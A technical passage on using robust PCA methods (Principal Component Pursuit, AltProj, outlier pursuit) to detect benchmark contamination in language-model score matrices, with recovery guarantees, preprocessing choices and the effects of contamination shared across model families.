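### Centring, standardising and the logit

The usual ways of preparing a score matrix can change its rank, its sparsity or the costs that PCP compares.

Centring subtracts each column's mean so that the benchmarks' average scores don't take up a factor of L. But a contaminated score also shifts the mean. Some columns in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix have only eight scores, so a 20-point spike in one of them raises its mean by 2.5 points. Centring then leaves a spike of 17.5 points and makes the seven clean scores 2.5 points too low. S must then have eight nonzero entries instead of one, unless L has an extra factor for that column. In a full column of 84 scores, the same spike raises the mean by only 0.24 points.

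Mateos and Giannakis (2011), in *Robust PCA as Bilinear Decomposition with Outlier-Sparsity Regularization*, call it unwise to centre with the ordinary mean when there are outliers. They estimate the means together with the factors and the outliers, and use the method to find aberrant responses to a personality questionnaire, whose responses form a table much like a score matrix. For PCP, it is simpler to subtract column medians, or to leave the table uncentred and accept one more factor in L.

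Standardising divides each column by its standard deviation. This or a similar rescaling is necessary if a matrix includes scores that aren't percentages, such as the Codeforces programming ratings in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, which can run into the thousands. PCP applies the same λ to a rating point as to a percentage point, so without rescaling the ratings would dominate the split. Rescaling columns doesn't change the rank of L or the support of S, but it changes the penalties on them, so PCP may return a different split.

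The spike also inflates the column's standard deviation, so it looks smaller when scores are divided by that standard deviation. Suppose a column has a standard deviation of 10 and memorisation lifts an otherwise average model by 40 points, or four standard deviations. In a column of 84 scores, the standard deviation rises to 10.9 and the gain shrinks to 3.7 standard deviations. In a column of eight, the standard deviation rises to 16.6 and the gain shrinks to 2.4. A robust measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation, would avoid most of this shrinkage. It would not help with benchmarks on which all models score nearly alike. If the standard deviation is 2 points on one benchmark and 20 on another, a chance fluctuation of 4 points on the first has the same weight as a memorised gain of 40 on the second.

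The logit transform acts on each score separately, so it can't spread a spike to other entries, but it does change the rank of L. For example, if one model is 2 logits stronger than another, the weaker model might score 88%, 50% and 12% on three increasingly difficult benchmarks, and the stronger one 98%, 88% and 50%. On the logit scale the gap is always 2, so one number per model and one per benchmark are enough to describe any table of this kind. In percentage points, the gaps are 10, 38 and 38. With many models and benchmarks, L needs extra factors to reproduce these uneven gaps, and if it doesn't include them, the misfit ends up in S.

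*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies the logit and then robust PCA to clean the human preference data used to train language models. Each entry in its table is the probability that people prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard model of such choices, the logit of that probability is the difference between two quality scores, so the transformed table has rank two. Robust PCA then removes comparisons that someone has corrupted. This is a good precedent for applying the logit before robust PCA, although the rank of the preference table follows from an assumed model of choice, while the rank of a score matrix has to be determined from the data.

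The logit of a score of 0 or 100 is infinite, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos clip such scores slightly before transforming them. For PCP, the exact limit could matter a good deal. A perfect score becomes 4.6 if it is clipped to 99 and 6.9 if it is clipped to 99.9, a difference as large as that between scores of 50 and 91. A limit very close to 100 could therefore create a spike for a model that answered everything correctly.

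The choice of transform hardly affects predictions of missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got almost the same median error with the logit, the closely related probit and each model's rank on the benchmark. Ranks are a poor choice for finding contamination, though, because they discard the size of a gain. If memorisation raised a model's score by 20 points, its rank would change only by the number of models it passed.

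### A non-convex alternative

Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues (2014), in *Non-convex Robust PCA*, work with rank and sparsity directly instead of using convex substitutes. Their method, AltProj, also alternates between L and S. It sets L to the best rank-k approximation of M − S, and then S to the entries of M − L whose absolute value is at least a threshold ζ. These entries keep their full size, so 20 stays 20, whereas the shrinking step in PCP reduces every entry it keeps. On pass t, counted from zero, the threshold is

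ζ = β(σₖ₊₁ + (½)ᵗσₖ)

where the σs are singular values of the current M − S and β is a constant. The threshold falls from pass to pass, so the largest spikes enter S first. The rank k starts at 1 and rises by one at each stage until it reaches a target r. Without these stages, large spikes left over from the coarse early threshold could swamp the weaker factors. That precaution is relevant to score matrices, where the first factor is so much larger than the rest.

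AltProj is much faster than PCP on large tables, but speed is not a concern at 84 × 133. More importantly, AltProj requires the analyst to choose the target rank. A target that is too low pushes genuine strengths into S, and published estimates of the rank range from two to eight, so the choice could determine which models are suspected of memorisation. PCP does not need the rank to be set in advance, although λ influences the rank it finds.

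The two methods also have different guarantees. The proof for AltProj allows spikes in at most 1/512 of the entries in any row or column, and fewer if the rank is above one or the singular vectors are uneven. In a row of 133 scores, that limit is about a quarter of an entry, so the guarantee does not cover even the single spike that PCP provably recovers. AltProj may well find that spike in practice, since constants like 512 usually reflect the method of proof more than how the algorithm behaves.

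### Requiring S to be non-negative

Memorisation should raise scores, which is a reason to allow no negative entries in S. Candès and colleagues remark that constraints of this kind are easy to add to PCP. The update for S becomes S ← max(M − L + Y/μ − λ/μ, 0), which sets negative values to zero. The constraint also makes the certificate easier to find, because entries of Y outside the support only have to stay below λ and can be as negative as the other conditions allow. If the true S has no negative entries, the constrained version therefore succeeds wherever the certificate proves that ordinary PCP does.

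The constraint is harmful when some scores are too low. Suppose 84 models all score 50% on every benchmark, except that one score is 30% because the marking software failed to read some answers. Ordinary PCP puts −20 in S and leaves L at 50. The constrained version can't put a negative entry in S, so the split that minimises its objective puts the whole table in L, with a second factor that describes almost nothing but the one marking failure. The low score then counts as low capability. Centring with the ordinary mean also conflicts with the constraint, because it shrinks a positive spike and makes the other entries in its column negative. It is usually safer to let S take both signs and treat only the positive entries as possible memorisation.

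*Exact Guarantees on the Absence of Spurious Local Minima* (2018) studies a different sign constraint, on the factors of L. For a score matrix with one factor, it would require abilities and loadings to be non-negative. That suits raw percentages, but not centred scores, which are negative for below-average models, or logit-transformed scores, which are negative below 50%.

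## What the recovery guarantees assume

PCP splits any matrix into two parts, even if it was not formed by adding a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S. Several theorems give conditions under which the two parts are the true L and S. At the size of a real suite, such as 84 models and 133 benchmarks, these theorems guarantee very little, so the case for using PCP on score matrices depends mainly on simulations.

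### The main theorem

The theorem behind the default λ comes from Candès and colleagues. Let L have n₁ rows, n₂ columns and rank r, and write N for the larger of n₁ and n₂ and n for the smaller. Suppose that:

- L is incoherent with parameter μ, in the sense defined below.
- S has m nonzero entries, and every set of m positions is equally likely to be its support.
- r ≤ ρᵣ n / (μ (log N)²), where the logarithm is natural.
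- m ≤ ρₛ n₁n₂.

Then PCP with λ = 1/√N returns L and S exactly with probability at least 1 − cN⁻¹⁰. The constants ρᵣ, ρₛ and c are positive and the same for every table.

Incoherence is a condition on U and V, the matrices whose columns are the singular vectors of L. Define the weight of a model as the sum of the squared entries in its row of U, and the weight of a benchmark as the same sum for its row of V. L is incoherent with parameter μ if

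weight of model i ≤ μr/n₁ for every i

weight of benchmark j ≤ μr/n₂ for every j

|(UVᵀ)ᵢⱼ| ≤ √(μr/(n₁n₂)) for every i and j

This μ is unrelated to the μ in the algorithm above. The weights of all models add up to r, so their average is r/n₁, and μ limits how far any one model's weight can exceed that average. μ can't be smaller than 1. In the 4 × 4 example, Model D has a weight of 36/81, or 0.44, and the average is 0.25, so μ must be at least 1.8. The largest entry of UVᵀ, for Model D on Benchmark 1, is also 0.44 and requires μ to be at least 3.2.

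### Cases that the conditions exclude

A table in which one model scores 20 on one benchmark and every other entry is zero could be L, because it has rank one, or S, because it has only one nonzero entry. No method can decide between the two from the table alone. The incoherence condition resolves the ambiguity by excluding such a table as L. The nonzero entry of UVᵀ is 1, so in an 84 × 133 table μ would have to be 11,172, and the bound on the rank would be far below one for any plausible ρᵣ.

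For a suite of benchmarks, incoherence means that no factor may depend on just one benchmark or one model. Suppose that only one benchmark in the suite tests chess, and that models' chess skill varies independently of their other abilities. L must then have a factor for that column alone. If L has rank two, μ is at least 133/2, or about 67.

PCP would probably misclassify this factor as contamination. If every model's chess score is d points above or below the common pattern, the extra factor adds about √84 × d = 9.2d to the nuclear norm. Putting the same deviations in S adds 84 × 0.0867 × d = 7.3d to the objective, which is smaller even though no model memorised anything. This case is plausible, since several of the principal components that Maimon and colleagues found depended mainly on a single task. A model with a profile unlike any other has a similar problem. Its row of deviations adds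 about the same amount in L as in S if the deviations are equally large, and less in S if they are uneven.

*Exact Guarantees on the Absence of Spurious Local Minima* includes an example in which one row and one column stand out together. In terms of scores, suppose one model has ability 10 and all others 1, and one benchmark has loading 10 and all others 1. The table has 100 where that model and benchmark meet, 10 along the rest of that row and column, and 1 everywhere else. It could be a rank-one table with no spikes, or a table of ones with spikes of 9 along a row and a column and a spike of 99 where they meet.

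The limit on the entries of UVᵀ matters because the dual certificate's entries outside the support must stay below λ. This limit equals λ√(μr/n), so the entries of UVᵀ alone stay below λ whenever μr < n.

Random support excludes a different kind of failure, in which spikes fill a whole column. Suppose the marking software returns zero for every model on Benchmark 3 of the example. The table still has rank one, because a loading of zero on Benchmark 3 reproduces the column, so no method can recover the true scores. If there are few enough spikes and they fall at random positions, they almost never fill a column. Contamination that reaches many models through a shared dataset would not fall at random positions.

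The theorem does not restrict the size or sign of the spikes, so they can all be positive, as memorisation effects are. Candès and colleagues first prove the result for spikes with random signs, then show that it also holds for any fixed pattern of signs if the permitted density of spikes is halved. They also prove that if PCP separates a table correctly, it still does so after some of the spikes are set back to zero.

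The probability in the theorem refers only to the positions of the spikes. For a given L, the theorem means that PCP succeeds for all but a tiny fraction of the possible sets of m positions. It does not give the probability that PCP succeeds on a particular suite with its own history of leaks.

### The bounds at real matrix sizes

For an 84 × 133 matrix, (log N)² is 4.89² = 23.9, so the bound on the rank is 84/23.9 = 3.5 times ρᵣ/μ. The table below gives the same calculation for other matrices, along with the value of ρᵣ/μ that would allow the number of factors reported for each.

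| Score matrix | Size | Highest permitted rank | Reported factors | ρᵣ/μ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 × 133 | 3.5 ρᵣ/μ | 2 | 0.57 |
| Smola, nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 5.0 ρᵣ/μ | 8 | 1.6 |
| Smola, MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 0.77 ρᵣ/μ | 2 | 2.6 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | 2.6 ρᵣ/μ | 8 | 3.0 |

Candès and colleagues do not give values for ρᵣ, ρₛ or c. Their proof only requires ρᵣ and ρₛ to be small enough, so it is impossible to tell whether the theorem covers any of these matrices. If ρᵣ were 0.1, even a perfectly incoherent square table would need about 940 rows and 940 columns for the theorem to allow rank two. For an 84 × 133 table, which has 11,172 cells, the theorem would allow up to 111 spikes if ρₛ were 0.01 and none if it were 0.00001.

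A realistic μ lowers the permitted rank further. If abilities and loadings on two factors followed normal distributions, there would usually be a model with high abilities on the same factors where some benchmark has high loadings, and the limit on UVᵀ would typically require a μ above 20. The permitted rank at 84 × 133 would then be below 0.18 ρᵣ. Raw percentages may be more even than these normal distributions imply, because their first factor includes the average score, but there is little reason to expect a μ near 1.

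The theorem also assumes a complete table without noise. A companion result by Candès and colleagues allows entries to be missing at random, but the gaps in real score matrices are not random.

### Why thousands of items do not make up for few models

Splitting benchmarks into single items can turn an 84 × 133 matrix into an 84 × 10,000 one, which lowers the bound on the rank from 3.5 to 0.99 times ρᵣ/μ despite the added data. The bound is proportional to the smaller dimension divided by the squared logarithm of the larger.

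More items help determine the models' abilities, but each new item has its own unknown loadings, and only the 84 results on that item can separate those loadings from its spikes. Suppose three models are known to be equally able and score 50, 50 and 70 on a new test. The third score is the odd one out. If there were only two models, scoring 50 and 70, either score could be the corrupted one, and results on 10,000 other tests would not show which.

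The default λ causes a second problem because it falls to 0.01 when N is 10,000. If only k items test a real skill, and their deviations are of equal size for all 84 models, putting the skill in S adds less to the objective than giving L another factor whenever k is below 10,000/84, or 119. A real skill tested by 100 items would therefore tend to end up in S. In the 84 × 133 table the limit is 1.6, so only skills tested by a single benchmark are at risk. A larger λ would protect the 100-item skill but would leave more memorised items in L.

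### Guarantees that do not need random positions

Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, proved a condition that holds for any placement of the spikes. It compares two numbers:

- a is the largest singular value that a table can have if its nonzero entries lie on the support of S and none exceeds 1 in absolute value.
- b is the largest entry that a table of the form UAᵀ + BVᵀ can have if its largest singular value is 1.

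If ab is below 1, no nonzero table can lie on the support of S and also have the form UAᵀ + BVᵀ. If such a table existed, we could scale it so that its largest singular value is 1. Its entries would then be at most b in absolute value, so its largest singular value would be at most ab, which is a contradiction because ab is below 1. For the table with one nonzero entry, a and b are both 1, which is why no method can determine whether it is L or S. If ab is below 1/6, PCP recovers L and S exactly for a suitable λ.

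A simpler version uses k, the largest number of spikes in any row or column. Since a is at most k and b is at most 2√(μr/n), recovery is certain for an n × n table if

k × √(μr/n) < 1/12

where μ only has to satisfy the limits on the weights. For n = 84, r = 2 and μ = 1, the square root is 0.154, so k has to be below 0.54. The condition therefore does not permit even one spike. Permitting one spike per row and column takes more than 288 models and benchmarks, and permitting ten takes more than 28,800, because k can grow only with the square root of n.

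Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest setting n to the larger dimension when the table isn't square. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, point out that this does not seem possible and that n should be the smaller dimension. With 84 models, the average weight of a model is r/84 however many items there are, so adding items can't loosen this condition either.

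Hsu and colleagues also have a better guarantee, with explicit constants and no assumption about positions. Let C be the largest squared entry of any singular vector, divided by the average squared entry of that vector. Their simplified condition permits n₁/(15Cr) spikes in each column and n₂/(15Cr) in each row. For an 84 × 133 table of rank two whose singular vectors each have entries of equal magnitude, C is 1, and the limits are two spikes per column and four per row. The guarantee then covers up to 266 wrong scores, or 2.4% of the table. Their general conditions raise the limits to five per column and eight per row, though with λ slightly below the default.

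This is the most useful of the guarantees at this size, but it depends heavily on C. The simplified condition allows no spikes once C exceeds 2.8, and C would be around 8 for normally distributed abilities and loadings. Hsu and colleagues also allow for noise, but their bound on the total absolute error in S is more than three times the total absolute noise. If the noise averages one point per score, the bound allows an average error of more than three points per cell, which is too loose to identify small memorisation effects.

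*Exact Guarantees on the Absence of Spurious Local Minima* covers the case where L has a single factor with positive abilities and loadings. It uses a different method, which searches directly for the abilities and loadings that minimise the sum of absolute residuals. It proves that this search cannot get stuck at a wrong answer if the smallest number of clean entries in any row or column exceeds 48κ⁴ times the largest number of corrupted ones, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest value among all abilities and loadings. With 84 models, this permits at most one corrupted score in any row or column, and only if κ is below 1.15. If κ were 2, each corrupted score would require more than 768 clean ones.

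### Success outside the guaranteed range

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, PCP provably recovers the single spike in the 84 × 133 table of ones, although the condition with 1/12 permits no spikes at that size. Vaswani and colleagues note that the assumptions behind such guarantees are often hard to verify in practice, so they treat practical accuracy as an equally important test of a method.

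In simulations, PCP does much better than the theorems guarantee. Candès and colleagues generated square tables with 500 to 3,000 rows, using normally distributed abilities and loadings, and placed spikes at random. At 500 × 500, PCP recovered a table of rank 25 with 25,000 spikes (10% of entries), and found the correct rank and number of spikes. For the theorem to cover that case, ρᵣ would have to be at least 1.9 even with μ = 1.

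In further experiments on 400 × 400 tables with varying rank and spike density, PCP succeeded in all ten trials for a large range of combinations. The range appeared to be larger still when each spike had the same sign as the entry of L it was added to. This case is closer to memorisation, which adds points to scores that are already positive.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested 25 × 25 tables, which are smaller than most score matrices. One example had rank two and 25 corrupted entries, 4% of the table, which put it far outside their condition for guaranteed recovery. They solved the problem for a range of λ and measured how much the split changed from one value to the next. The split was stable at low λ, where everything went into S; at high λ, where everything went into L; and in a middle range, where it was typically correct. An analyst can look for the same middle range in a real score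 matrix, where the true split is unknown.

The method in *Exact Guarantees on the Absence of Spurious Local Minima* also worked in cases its guarantee doesn't cover. In random symmetric tables with 10 to 100 rows, it found the correct factor even when 35% of the entries were too high by 2, an error about twice the size of the average clean entry. The underlying values ranged from nearly 0 to 2, so κ was far too large for the theorem to apply.

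These results make it plausible that PCP can separate a modest number of spikes in a suite of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They don't establish it, because the simulated tables were complete, noise-free and exactly low-rank, with spikes at random positions. The dominance of the general factor in real scores is less of a concern because, without noise, recovery depends on the singular vectors of L and the positions and signs of the spikes, but not on the singular values. A weak second factor is then as easy to recover as a strong one.

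In Candès and colleagues' surveillance videos, the moving people cover connected patches of the image rather than random pixels, so the theorem does not necessarily apply, yet the results look good. Analysts of test scores cannot check their results by eye in the same way, because they cannot see which points a model gained by memorisation. They can instead add spikes of known size at plausible positions to the L fitted to a real suite and count how many PCP finds. In the noiseless case, if PCP succeeds with a given set of spikes, it also succeeds with any subset of them.

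Knowing from outside information which scores are suspect would make the problem easier. In another set of 400 × 400 simulations, Candès and colleagues deleted the corrupted entries and filled the gaps by minimising the nuclear norm alone. This method recovered the matrix over a much wider range of ranks and densities than PCP, which isn't given the locations of the corrupted entries. If release dates or training records point to particular scores, an analyst may get better results by hiding those scores and predicting them from the rest.

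### A guarantee designed for benchmark scores

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues developed a low-rank theory for language-model scores in *Certifiable Evaluation*. They assume each score is a sum over r factors of the model's capability times the task's requirement, plus noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They use a model's scores on a chosen set of tasks to derive prediction intervals for its scores on unseen tasks, and prove that a set with fewer than r tasks can't give informative intervals. On 157 models and 86 tasks, the effective rank was eight, and the share of scores inside the 95% intervals was within 0.8 percentage points of 95%.

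Their model has no sparse term, so it has to treat a memorised gain as either noise or capability. If the gain occurs on one of the chosen tasks, it can raise the estimate of the evaluated model's capabilities, and with it the predicted scores on tasks that the evaluated model has never seen. The reported coverage does not rule this out, because the intervals would still look accurate if contamination raised scores on both the chosen and the held-out tasks.

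## Contamination shared across models or benchmarks

The main recovery theorem assumes that the nonzero entries of S fall at random positions. Contamination tends to occur in groups, because models share training data and a developer may prepare for many benchmarks at once. Grouped entries are much harder for PCP to separate than scattered ones. In an 84 × 133 matrix, equal gains by 12 models on the same 12 benchmarks are enough to give the correct split a higher value of the objective that PCP minimises than a split that counts the gains as capability.

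### How contamination spreads

Contamination is shared most directly through a common web page. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for very large text collections, searched for the test items of 24 benchmarks in two public training datasets, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It counted an item as contaminated if at least 80% of the item's 50-character passages appeared anywhere in the searched text. The table gives the percentage of contaminated items for six benchmarks.

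| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| OpenbookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If two developers train on DCLM-baseline without filtering it, the dataset exposes their models to the same third of ARC-Challenge and none of HellaSwag. For 83% of the contaminated items in that dataset, the text included the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. The three problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, could only have reached models trained on newer text. These percentages measure what the training data contained, and a model may remember little of it.

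Some datasets contribute far more contamination than others. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched its models' training data for items from 18 benchmarks and deleted every matching document. It found that contamination was rare overall, but about two-thirds of the deleted documents came from four datasets, one of them a public collection of instruction-style data. Any model trained on that collection without a similar filter is exposed to the same benchmark items. The filter also misses paraphrased or translated items.

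A benchmark and a training set can also share a source. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, notes that EuroLLM and other models were trained on the book collection behind LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a logic test and part of the training data came from the same pool of puzzles, so 175 of the 450 test items shared a 13-word sequence with the training pool. Removing those items changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. The remaining items may have differed in difficulty from those removed, but a range this wide suggests that some models had memorised far more than others from the same pool.

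A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of a base model, so it inherits whatever the base model memorised unless later training overwrites it. There is little direct evidence of this. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects contamination test results for seven multilingual benchmarks. The base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B have matching results on nearly all of them, but the tests found contamination in most of the models, so the versions would often match by chance. Inheritance could still affect a large part of a score matrix. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compares 61 models, including 26 from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 13 of those 26 are fine-tuned versions of the other 13.

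A developer can also raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. The Gaperon team did this deliberately by adding the full test sets of several benchmarks late in training, and reported a substantial effect on the final scores. More commonly, developers prepare models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in technical reports that the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo had included instruction data in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 had rewritten some of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had chosen their data mix based on its effect on benchmark scores.

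### When a majority of models gains

The 84 × 133 example with equal scores shows how many models can share a gain before PCP fails. Suppose that every model would score 50 on every benchmark, and that k models gain 20 points on the same one. By the optimality conditions, the certificate Y must equal λ at each of the k gains and be at least −λ at the other n₁ − k entries of that column. The column of Y must also add up to √(n₁/n₂), because that is the sum of the same column of UVᵀ, and every column of W adds up to zero. These conditions can hold together only if

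kλ − (n₁ − k)λ ≤ √(n₁/n₂)

With the default λ, this becomes

k ≤ (n₁/2)(1 + 1/√min(n₁, n₂))

For 84 models the limit is 42 × 1.109 = 46.6, so at most 46 models can share the gain. The other optimality conditions also hold at 46, and PCP recovers all 46 gains exactly. Just above the limit, PCP's answer changes quickly.

| Models that gained 20 points | Benchmark's score in L, for all models | S for contaminated models | S for clean models |
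|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 50 | +20 | 0 |
| 47 | 54.6 | +15.4 | −4.6 |
| 48 | 65.6 | +4.4 | −15.6 |
| 49 | 70 | 0 | −20 |

When 49 models are contaminated, they form the majority, so PCP fits the benchmark as 20 points easier than it is and gives the 35 clean models negative entries in S. An analyst who looked only at positive entries would miss the contamination. The limit of 46 doesn't depend on the size of the gain, although a larger gain would require a few more contaminated models before it moved completely into L.

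Swapping rows and columns gives a limit of 73 of the 133 benchmarks for a single model that gains on many of them. Once the model gains 20 points on 77 benchmarks, its score in L is 70 on every benchmark, and S contains −20 for each of the 56 benchmarks where its score was not inflated.

These limits are generous because they assume equally able models. When abilities differ, the condition compares the total ability of the contaminated models with that of the clean ones, so strong models count for more. Suppose half of the 84 models would score 30 on every benchmark and the other half 70. If contamination raises the scores of strong models only, PCP fails once 34 of them are affected. This pattern is realistic because newer models are usually stronger and train on newer text, which contains more of the recent benchmarks.

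Contamination shared across model families can also take a matrix past the limit. In a 61 × 24 matrix like that of Zhang and colleagues, the limit is 36 contaminated models if all the models are equally able. The 26 Qwen models alone would stay below it, but if the eight Llama and eight Gemma models had seen the same items, 42 models would be contaminated.

### Gains that look like an ability

Contamination can also spread over many models and many benchmarks without reaching a majority of either. Suppose each model has an exposure eᵢ, which depends on how much of the web it trained on, and each benchmark has an availability aⱼ, which depends on how many of its items are on the web. If the gain of model i on benchmark j is eᵢ × aⱼ, then S has rank one. This is the same form as an ability multiplied by a loading, so PCP can put S in L as one more factor.

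PCP favours putting shared contamination in L when that adds less to the objective than putting it in S. If p models each gain g points on the same q benchmarks, the gains add λpqg to the objective in S, and at most √(pq) × g as an extra factor in L. The amount for L is smaller whenever pq is greater than 1/λ², which is 133 for an 84 × 133 matrix. A block of 12 models and 12 benchmarks exceeds this with 144 entries, or 1.3% of the table. By comparison, PCP recovered randomly placed spikes in 10% of the entries in the 500 × 500 simulations by Candès and colleagues.

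The product of exposure and availability only approximates the gain from contamination, which should also be proportional to the share of items that the model would otherwise get wrong. Accounting for this doesn't help PCP much, because if L has rank r, these gains have rank at most r + 1, and a few factors can still reproduce them.

In the worst case, availability is proportional to the loadings. In the earlier 4 × 4 example, Model B has an ability of 40 and scores 40, 32, 24 and 20. If contamination added 10, 8, 6 and 5 points, its scores would be 50, 40, 30 and 25, the same as Model C's. The table would still have rank one, so there would be no extra factor to indicate contamination. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of research on biased test items, describes the same ambiguity in human testing, where a bias proportional to each item's loading cannot be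 distinguished from a difference in ability.

Stanford AIMS Lab points out that measuring an unwanted influence makes it much less of a problem, because an analyst can then control for it. Measuring contamination would mean searching each model's training data and recording how many items from each benchmark it contains. Only developers can do this for models whose training data is secret.

### Giving every model the same preparation

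If unequal preparation is one of the factors in L, giving every model the same preparation should shrink that factor. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 61 models, each with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training questions. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, for 1,464 fine-tuned models in total, and tested each one on the same benchmark's test set. Then they compared the principal components of the score matrix before and after fine-tuning.

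| Share of variance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models, first component | 70% | 86% |
| All 61 models, second component | 13% | 7% |
| Qwen models only, first component | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen models only, second component | 9% | 2% |

The benchmarks also ranked the models more similarly. Kendall's τ is 1 when two benchmarks put all models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Its average over pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. The biggest outlier had been NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options. Its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

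Zhang and colleagues conclude that the additional components found before fine-tuning may reflect different exposure to the benchmark tasks. The models may instead have differed in skill, with fine-tuning removing the differences. If one model has much more medical knowledge than another, training both on thousands of medical exam questions may narrow the gap. The medical factor would then shrink even though it had measured real knowledge.

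There is good evidence for the preparation account on MMLU. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the MMLU test without listed options, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to less than 1. Newer models also had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag in this format. If the newer models had known more, they should have kept much of their lead on MMLU, so they had mostly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

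The same researchers also created such a gap on purpose. They fine-tuned models from before November 2023 on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they trained both groups further on the same data, the differences fell to 0.6 points. This shows that the adjustment can remove an advantage from preparation, but it would probably also shrink an advantage in real mathematical skill. The mathematics data contained about 600,000 problems, enough to teach some mathematics as well as the format of the test.

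Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They used ordinary documents from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning produced the new rankings by accident, but it doesn't rule out the loss of real skills. Perplexity on general text is a broad measure, so it should also agree better with the scores if fine-tuning removes specialised skills and leaves only general ability. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51, which is hard to interpret because instruction tuning itself worsens perplexity on ordinary text.

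The choice of benchmarks probably favours the result as well. Zhang and colleagues dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of the models failing to improve. Differences between models would be most likely to remain on benchmarks where fine-tuning can't raise scores.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a form of preparation that teaches much less. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The first stage trains the model on a single question with its correct answer, to teach it the format. The second stage trains it on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and rewards it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. When Wang and Heckel, who developed the method, trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the accuracies were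 almost the same, so the gains weren't limited to the questions used in training.

They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions were 27 points better on average before the treatment. Afterwards the gap had almost disappeared, although the model had received hardly any new information from outside. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead, possibly because their developers had trained them on the output of a much stronger model, which may have added real skill.

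This makes it hard to argue that fine-tuning levels the scores only by teaching every model the same content. Much of the difference in the mathematics scores came from familiarity with the task, but at least one difference that was probably real remained after fine-tuning. The result covers only mathematical reasoning and a few families of models, so it doesn't show how much of the drop from 13% to 7% in Zhang and colleagues' second component came from preparation. At most, the evidence supports the claim that preparation accounted for a substantial part of the drop.

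Fine-tuning all models on a benchmark's training set doesn't give the clean ones the test answers that contaminated ones have memorised, so a memorisation effect could stand out more clearly once differences in preparation have shrunk. The comparison of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own descendants would miss any test items that the base model memorised, because the descendants would all have inherited them. Fine-tuning models for a whole suite of benchmarks is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues note that many benchmarks no longer come with training data and that some companies don't easily allow fine-tuning of their models.

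### Searching for whole models or benchmarks

When a whole row or column deviates, a method that looks for rows or columns may do better than PCP. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, replace S with a matrix C in which most columns are zero:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ(‖c₁‖ + ‖c₂‖ + …) subject to L + C = M

Here ‖cⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries in column j of C. Twenty equal gains in one column add about 4.5 (√20) times as much to this penalty as a single gain, but 20 times as much to the PCP penalty. The method therefore penalises gains less when they fill a few columns than when they are scattered across many. *Two Proposals for Robust PCA Using Semidefinite Programming* (McCoy and Tropp, 2010) independently arrived at the same formula for rows. With one model per row and one benchmark per column, the column version can be used to find unusual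 benchmarks and the row version to find unusual models.

The guarantee for outlier pursuit needs no random positions, and the outlying columns can contain anything. If they make up a share γ of all columns, the method identifies them when

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr)

where r is the rank of the clean part and μ measures how unevenly its columns contribute, with 1 as the best case. For μ = 1 and rank two, this permits 4 unusual benchmarks out of 133, or 3 unusual models out of 84. At rank eight it permits one benchmark and no models. Xu and colleagues also show that no method can succeed in general once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), which is a third of the columns at rank two. The columns could then form three equal groups, each with its own pattern, and any of the three could be the outliers.

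Outlier pursuit can only find a column that the clean columns can't reproduce, so it would miss Model B in the example where contamination makes its scores identical to Model C's. It can also miss a large group of models that share the same deviations. Once the number of such models exceeds 1/λ², an extra factor in L adds less to the objective than putting the deviations in C. With the λ that Xu and colleagues recommend for up to three outliers, this happens at 17 models, so contamination shared by a large model family could again be mistaken for a distinct ability.

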